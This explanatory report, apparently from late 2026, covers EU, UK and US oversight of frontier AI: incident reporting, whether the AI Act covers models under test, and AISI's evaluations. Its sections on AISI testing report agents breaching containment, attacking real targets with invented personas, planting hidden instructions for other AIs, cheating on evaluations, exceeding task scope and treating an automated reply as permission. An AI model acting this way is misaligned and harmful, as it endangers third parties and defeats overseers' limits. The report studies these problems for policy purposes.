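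### What the incident reports left out

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office needed to ask more questions because the Commission still had no overall picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports. She said that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

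Her remarks describe two problems. If a developer knows about an incident and doesn't report it, the Office can ask for the information and threaten a fine. But if the developer doesn't know about the incident, an honest answer will leave it out, and the Office can do little except require better monitoring. Most of the delay in the Medicare case came from the second problem.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that, in its new questions, the Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and security. Virkkunen also wanted to know which models were responsible. The questions cover incidents that the companies had not considered reportable.

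In these descriptions, though, the Commission does not mention asking how many runs each company had searched, or how it had searched them. Without this information, the Office could not compare the answers fairly. Suppose one company reports ten breaches after searching 10 million runs and another reports two after searching 20,000. The first found more breaches, but its rate is one in a million, compared with one in 10,000 for the second. Even these rates could be misleading if the second company had searched only its best-monitored tests. Anthropic published the number of runs in its own review in July, so the Office can reasonably expect the same figure from other companies.

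The Office can check some of the answers against outside evidence, such as Hugging Face's logs and the wiki's edit history, but it has much less of it for incidents like the Medicare breach. The threat of a fine gives the companies a reason to be careful, but the Office can impose one only if it finds out that an answer was wrong.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The companies might also object that the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the developer puts it on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased research prototype.

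Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, made this objection to Euronews, as Bot Mutiny reports. He said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not envisaged agents escaping during tests. He also thought it a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service, since the developer never meant anybody to use it.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this view, the Hugging Face breach qualifies because the company operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

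The comparison is a reason to regulate the escape, but it doesn't establish that this Act already does. The Act's exclusion depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an attack on a European company doesn't obviously change that. The same article says that testing "in real world conditions" falls outside the exclusion, but this doesn't seem to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face.

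The Commission has a better argument that doesn't depend on where the agents went. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. KultureGeek points to this wording, and Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the article didn't cover such research, it is hard to see what the word "development" would add. The companies could reply that the duty applies to a model only once it is on the market, so it covers development risks for models that reach customers but not for a prototype that never does.

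That reply is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. If OpenAI had also released the model in the EU before the attack, the exclusion would not cover it, because the exclusion applies only to activity before a model goes on the market. The Office could then ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk that the model would join an attack without being told to. In Anthropic's case, whether the exclusion applies may depend on whether each breach happened before or after the model involved was released. The Commission might therefore be able to pursue part of each case without settling the wider dispute.

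If the Act covered every internal experiment, researchers might have to prepare compliance documents for models that they discard after a week. Excluding all testing would let a company switch off its safeguards and run its strongest models in a badly isolated environment, with no duty under the Act to tell the Office what happened. The anonymous official's position is between these two, but it would still leave the Office without early warnings. OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a training run on 26 May. Under the official's test, that event would probably have become reportable only if it had affected somebody in the EU, and by then the most useful time to intervene would have passed.

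For now, the companies are answering the questions. If the Commission fines a company, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and judges may have to decide what the exclusion means. Until then, the Office can't be sure it could compel a company to answer questions about an unreleased model.

### Who else receives the information

The AI Office is one of several bodies that enforce the Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems in their countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The Office is responsible for general-purpose models, for systems that a developer builds on its own model, and for AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT therefore falls under the Office, while a hospital's diagnostic tool that runs on OpenAI's model would normally fall under a national authority.

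The hospital's regulator might need to know about a fault that only OpenAI can explain. If it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must send any information it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model developer, and they must tell the Commission immediately about serious incidents with high-risk systems. But legislators have postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so the Office can't expect many such reports soon.

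After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a European victim would normally report to the police, a cybersecurity agency or a data protection authority, while the developer would report to the AI Office. If Hugging Face's report had stayed with one authority and OpenAI's with another, neither authority would have seen both sides of the attack. Article 55 requires reports to national authorities only "as appropriate", so someone has to decide that an incident concerns those authorities.

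The AI Board is the main forum in which member states coordinate. It discusses how to implement the Act, as it did at the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) in March. The Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and inform it before acting on an alert from the scientific panel. These requirements give national governments a chance to add what they know, but they also add a step when the Office needs to act quickly.

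The scientific panel adds expertise that the Office would struggle to hire. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts in June, most of whom work in universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report. Members serve for two years in a personal capacity and have signed confidentiality declarations. If the panel needs data from a company for its own work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

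At the October meeting, according to the Euronews report, the experts warned Virkkunen that leading developers had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported. They then contributed questions to the Office's requests, which is a more direct influence than most advisory groups have. The panel is very new, and its members were still defining their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control when they first met in person on 23 November.

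The Office's own capacity is harder to judge. When the Commission announced the Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and administrators, according to Report's *В Еврокомиссии создадут офис по искусственному интеллекту*. The number working there in 2026 may differ. The planned total also included people who promote AI research and investment, and only one of the planned units specialised in the safety of the most capable models. The number of engineers who can read agent transcripts is probably a much better guide to the Office's evaluation capacity than its total staff. The three investigators whom OpenAI invited were looking at only one incident and still had too many transcripts to read in the time available.

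### How the Act provides for its own review

The Act, as adopted in 2024, sets dates for reviewing whether it works. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office and report on whether it has enough powers and resources. By the same date, and every four years afterwards, the Commission must assess how well the Act's system of supervision works. By 2 August 2029, and every four years afterwards, it must review the whole Act and consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. The Commission can then propose that the European Parliament and the member states amend the Act.

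The 2028 review will come two years after the Office gained its powers, so reviewers should have a useful record to examine. But frontier developers release several generations of models in two years, and a flaw that appeared in July 2026 could go uncorrected until 2028 if everybody waited for the review. Before then, the Commission can adjust the computing threshold without a new law, and the AI Office can work with companies and experts to revise the Code. If the Code's deadlines or incident categories prove wrong, the Office could correct them faster than California can change its statutory definition. The revised Code would still bind only the companies that sign it, and the Act's own definition would stay the same.

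Legislators can also act ahead of schedule. They amended the Act before enforcement began, postponing the rules for high-risk systems. They could not have based that change on how the rules worked in practice, because the rules had not yet applied to anyone.

For the general reviews, the Act tells the Commission to pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties imposed by member states, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. A low number of new companies may be a rough sign that the rules are too strict, although companies enter or avoid a market for many other reasons. The list does not include incidents with general-purpose models. The Commission can still use its incident reports, company replies and evaluations, and member states must supply information when it asks. But much of this material is confidential, and when the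 Commission evaluates the AI Office, it will be judging one of its own departments. Members of the Parliament will find it hard to check the Commission's conclusions unless it publishes at least some totals.

One useful statistic would be the share of independently discovered incidents that developers had already reported. For example, if developers reported 20 incidents in a year and journalists and researchers independently found 10, including 4 that developers had already reported, the share would be 40%. If developers reported the same share of all incidents, their 20 reports would imply about 50 incidents in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

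The true number would probably be higher than 50. Large and visible incidents are easier for both developers and journalists to find, so the overlap between reported incidents and those in the press would make the reporting system look more complete than it is. The comparison also works only if the Office separates reports that arrived before the press coverage from those it prompted. For the German wiki, that would require the date that the Commission has declined to give.

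## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests the strongest models before their release, although no British law requires developers to give it access. The European Commission, by contrast, has the legal power to test a frontier model, but by early December 2026 it had only sent developers questions about the summer's incidents.

The government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments can make effective policy on AI only if they understand the technology better than they do now. The institute therefore produces evidence for decision-makers elsewhere, but it can't fine a company or stop a release.

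### Money, staff and access

The government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025, and its yearly budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

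The institute's cyber tests take a lot of work to build but are fairly cheap to run. In 2026 the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released that year would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A US security company helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so all 12 together probably cost around $2,000.

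Staff have to replace each test that models master, so specialists' time is scarcer than computing power, at least for tests like this one. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and its first sets of tests took them thousands of hours.

Developers give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, and it can't buy that access with a larger budget. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

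Britain lost some of that access within weeks. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had received Mythos 5.1. He said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

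On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again get models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had already resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan replied that a country dependent on technology from elsewhere had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any such result would last (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

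### How a test works

AISI said in 2024 that it focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Developers give the institute's staff access to a version of the model that may differ from the one that later goes on sale. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that the terms of such access vary greatly between companies, countries and agreements, with no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Weak arrangements could let hackers reach a model before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

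The institute tests models on 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The institute measured difficulty by timing human experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must link many steps into one attack.

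Testers then try to get the model's best performance, since a poor result might only mean that they gave it too few resources. Results depend heavily on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) they allow per attempt. On the ranges, they allow up to 100 million. On the narrow tasks, they allow only 2.5 million so that they can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the lower limit understates what models can do.

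The testers can also switch off the developer's safeguards to measure what the model can do, or leave them on to measure how hard they are to bypass. With the safeguards on, for example, specialists at the institute search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. An official deciding whether a product was safe would want both results, because strong safeguards can partly make up for dangerous capabilities.

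Staff score a model by how often it completes a task or how many steps of a range it gets through. They also calculate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold.

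By May the best models had become too good for this measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the small token allowance, so the suite could show that the model had a long horizon but could not measure its length.

Evaluations also require checking how the model got its answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task or doing something the rules forbid, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

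The institute works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds and publishes many of its results. The NCSC turns the cyber findings into advice for British organisations. Ministers sometimes learn of results before the public does. The prime minister had early access to the Zero Energy results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

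### The 32-step network attack

In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

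Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but not reliably. Its three successes raised its average. In the other seven attempts, it must have averaged about 18 steps, not far ahead of Opus 4.6.

In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about equally often. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never completed that range, which strengthens the case that the newer version had improved.

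These ranges were easy targets in some respects. The models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given network access.

Zero Energy, which the institute reported on in December, had much stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The simulated computers had automated protection, but no security team was watching them.

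### The July test that reached real people

In late July the institute ran seven models, 122 times in all, to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions.

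| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

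The rate implied by the table, about one run in five, is a poor estimate of how often a single isolated Mythos 5 agent would misbehave. The runs influenced one another because one agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and one person's caution had stopped the worst attempt.

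By then, the institute already had information that gave it reason to be careful. OpenAI had announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the activity began, and the institute had published its own findings on cheating. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

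Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The institute agrees that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour, but says the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but never explained how agents could use the internet. In some runs, the institute had also set up the task wrongly, so agents believed they could solve it only by going outside its limits. That error can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

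The institute's test had effects outside the laboratory, although the institute found no resulting real-world harm. GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. GitHub staff and the institute removed what the agents had left on the platform and notified the users the agents had contacted.

The institute said it would restrict internet access in its cyber ranges, build monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The institute and METR were still discussing its scope when the institute published its account.

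Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. But it made another set-up error that let the models start further inside the simulated network than its staff intended. The error made the test easier, but this time it put nobody outside at risk.

### The September results on GPT-6 Astra

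The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time to see whether it would attack software outside its task. The tests ran in a simulation with the cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). As in July, the attacks involved fake identities and attempts to deceive developers.

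The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere. Vague instructions may therefore explain some of the behaviour, but not all of it.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Such a request could prevent harm if a person answers it, but an automatic reply may make matters worse.

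### What the tests cannot show

The institute describes "simulation awareness" as the main limitation of the September results. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. This is a realistic worry because models can learn a lot about their surroundings. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator.

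This is hard to correct for because the true rate for GPT-6 Astra could be higher or lower than 29.2%. A model might behave well because it suspects someone is watching, in which case the test understates the danger, or it might attack freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Even in July, when the targets were real, the institute couldn't tell exactly when the agents realized they were real.

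Tests can also miss risks that nobody has thought of. Before July, the institute had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people, so it had no test for that. It found that information from earlier incidents helped it assess GPT-6 Astra, but it calls the search for entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly says of its own results that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

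Test results are also only a rough guide to what happens after release. The public version of a model normally has filters that block cyberattacks, so it should be less dangerous than the version the institute tested with those filters off. But an attacker may have more money, better tools or the skill to guide the model, and the institute did not measure how much the models it tested could help such an attacker. It describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum for what the models can do.

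### Whether the findings changed anything

Developers' safeguards have improved while the institute has been testing them, though every system it tested still had some weakness. DSIT, the department that ran the institute in 2025, reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the institute's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute helps companies strengthen their safeguards, but the companies also do their own work, and the figure doesn't separate the effects of the two.

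An effect on release decisions is harder to find. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the institute published its results on supply-chain attacks 25 days later. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the Zero Energy results came out. OpenAI says it released that model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had, and customers need an additional security review for wider access. It may have taken these steps because of the institute's findings or planned them anyway. British law doesn't require the company to explain how it weighed the results.

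The findings have had a clearer effect on the British government. The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in their 29 November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this conclusion highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

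Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the next day and had it published. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the principles he wants in the agreement, including quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers.

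The letter was probably not the only cause. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI.

The NCSC can act on test results without waiting for ministers to negotiate. After the Zero Energy tests, it told organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to disconnect systems that don't need the internet. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, though it had become more urgent.

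### Voluntary access or legal powers

Ministers have so far preferred voluntary access, which needs no legislation and can change as quickly as the models do. It also relies on trust, because developers let the institute switch off their filters only as long as they regard it as a reliable partner, and they might be less open with a body that could punish them for the results. De Zoete told MPs that these "trusted relationships" allow the institute to test models that represent leaps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Unflattering results don't seem to have damaged the relationship with OpenAI so far, since the institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra in September and still got to test the next version.

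In August, Narayan said the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if the current approach stopped protecting the public, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. The prospect of regulation gives companies some reason to keep cooperating.

Parliamentary committees want to go further. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports. In November a House of Commons committee on business and science published a more detailed plan. It listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and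 near misses. Companies had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it heard that they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

The Commons committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or tests, and delay releases. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that this regulator would be separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The separation might help the institute keep developers' trust, but only partly, because developers would know that its findings could reach the regulator.

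A legal right of access would help most against a company that refused to cooperate for its own reasons. It would have been much less useful in September, when the White House asked the companies to hold back. Britain could forbid the sale of untested models, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a sales ban would have given it little reason to hand the model over. The threat of a ban would be more effective if a company wanted to sell its model worldwide.

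Some legislators have tried to add powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before the House of Lords. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government rejects the single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government has also rejected an emergency power to switch off AI systems, which a group of MPs proposed in May.

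In October, Narayan announced that the government's own changes to the bill may include reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she adds that the reporting duty might apply only to victims, meaning the operators of essential services. Under such a rule, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital would have to report an intruder it might not be able to identify, while the developer that held the agent's logs would not have to report anything.

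## The US federal testing centre and the 2026 executive order

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the British institute's American counterpart, gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and like the British institute it can't stop a release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate, classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. He gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, the final say over which models meet the test's threshold.

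### A small centre with three names

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. These agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

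Under Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Commerce Department planned a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report to it regularly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule took effect, and the centre continued to depend on voluntary access. His administration renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. It received its present name in autumn 2026, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence".

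ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes instability at the centre. In April, a new director lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

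Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear how the arrangement works or whether any findings have been changed. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

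The critics' worry is harder to test now that the centre no longer publishes its reports. When it did, readers could compare them with what the White House said about a model. If an official softened a finding today, probably only the staff who wrote it would notice.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale AI developed with the centre and released in late October. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified that it could serve a dangerous purpose. This suggests to officials that developers need to work on when their models refuse, as well as on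 whether they can detect a risk.

### What the executive order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and choose a threshold.
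2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

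Each of these steps is voluntary for the developer. The order states that it does not authorise any licence or permit for releasing models, so a company could legally release a model that the NSA considered dangerous.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the draft that the White House rejected in May allowed the government up to 90 days, longer than the signed order does, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, to the officials the agencies consult when designing the process. Commerce has years of experience testing frontier models, but the order does not name it among those the NSA director must consult about a particular model, so the department has no guaranteed say in the result.

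The access period also depends on a planned release, because it is counted back 30 days from the release date. It therefore wouldn't apply to a model that a company never plans to release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research prototype, which a company may never plan to release. The company could still voluntarily ask the NSA to assess the prototype.

The benchmark might not have predicted the attack anyway. It measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI already knew that its agents were capable hackers, since it was testing their hacking skills. It did not anticipate that hundreds of them would ignore the limits of their task. A model's skill may not show whether it will respect its limits, so officials need to measure both. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, which includes whether models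 act on human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the process could also miss a risk if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about their training data and test results, and the details they hand over could attract hackers to the government's systems.

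Companies may find it harder to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary "in form" but stresses how much machinery it creates. According to the Congressional Research Service, by early July the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies might cooperate with the NSA hoping to avoid similar treatment, but they might also become less willing to show officials what their models can do.

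The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. Until the White House publishes it, outsiders can't check what the companies have agreed to, including how long the government gets with a model and what happens when the NSA and a developer disagree.

### Who holds the results, and who can act on them

The order divides the work among many offices. The table follows the information from the classified test to those who might use it.

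| Who | What they can learn | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director | Benchmark results for the models that developers submit | Designate a model as covered, but not block its release |
| Developer | Whatever assessments the government shares "as appropriate" | Delay, change or restrict the model |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Results on which the NSA director consults it | Order civilian federal agencies to improve their defences |
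| CAISSI | Its own test results; NIST is consulted on the classified process | Advise, and help developers improve |
| White House | Results from its advisers and, informally, from CAISSI | Press companies to hold back a model |
| Congress | What the agencies tell it | Change the law or the agencies' budgets |
| States and the public | Only what others publish | States can legislate; the public can complain or vote |

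The chain works best for cyber defence. If the NSA finds that a new model can exploit widely used software, CISA can tell federal agencies to fix it, and trusted partners can start fixing their own systems before the model goes on general sale. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies can coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

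It works less well for overseeing developers. The NSA has the test results but can't stop a release. The White House can press a company to hold back a model, but may have only a summary of the tests. Companies may not know which agency to deal with. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of openness, and that civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to coordinate their work.

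The NSA leads the work on the standard together with the Treasury and CISA, and its director alone also decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch errors in either step, and proposes that federally funded research centres carry out the assessments.

If the threshold is too high, the NSA will pass over dangerous models, and the public will never learn that it tested them. A threshold that is too low will delay developers whose models add little risk. A developer that thinks its own model is harmless can complain, but it can't show that the NSA treated a competitor differently, because it doesn't know the competitor's result.

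Test designers also make ordinary mistakes. The British institute published the set-up errors in two of its 2026 tests, so readers could allow for them when judging the results. If an NSA analyst made a similar mistake, only colleagues with security clearances could find it.

Classification also makes it harder to learn from what happens after a release. Suppose the NSA decides that a model falls below the threshold, and six months later criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. The hospital may tell the police, security researchers may publish an account, and the developer may report to California, but none of them would know that the case contradicted an NSA assessment. Only the NSA could notice the contradiction, and somebody there would have to follow the incident and look up the old result.

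The intelligence committees in Congress can question the NSA in private about its classified work, and the agency has an inspector general. Both can find out whether officials followed the process, but they would need their own technical experts to tell whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

### The case for secrecy and central control

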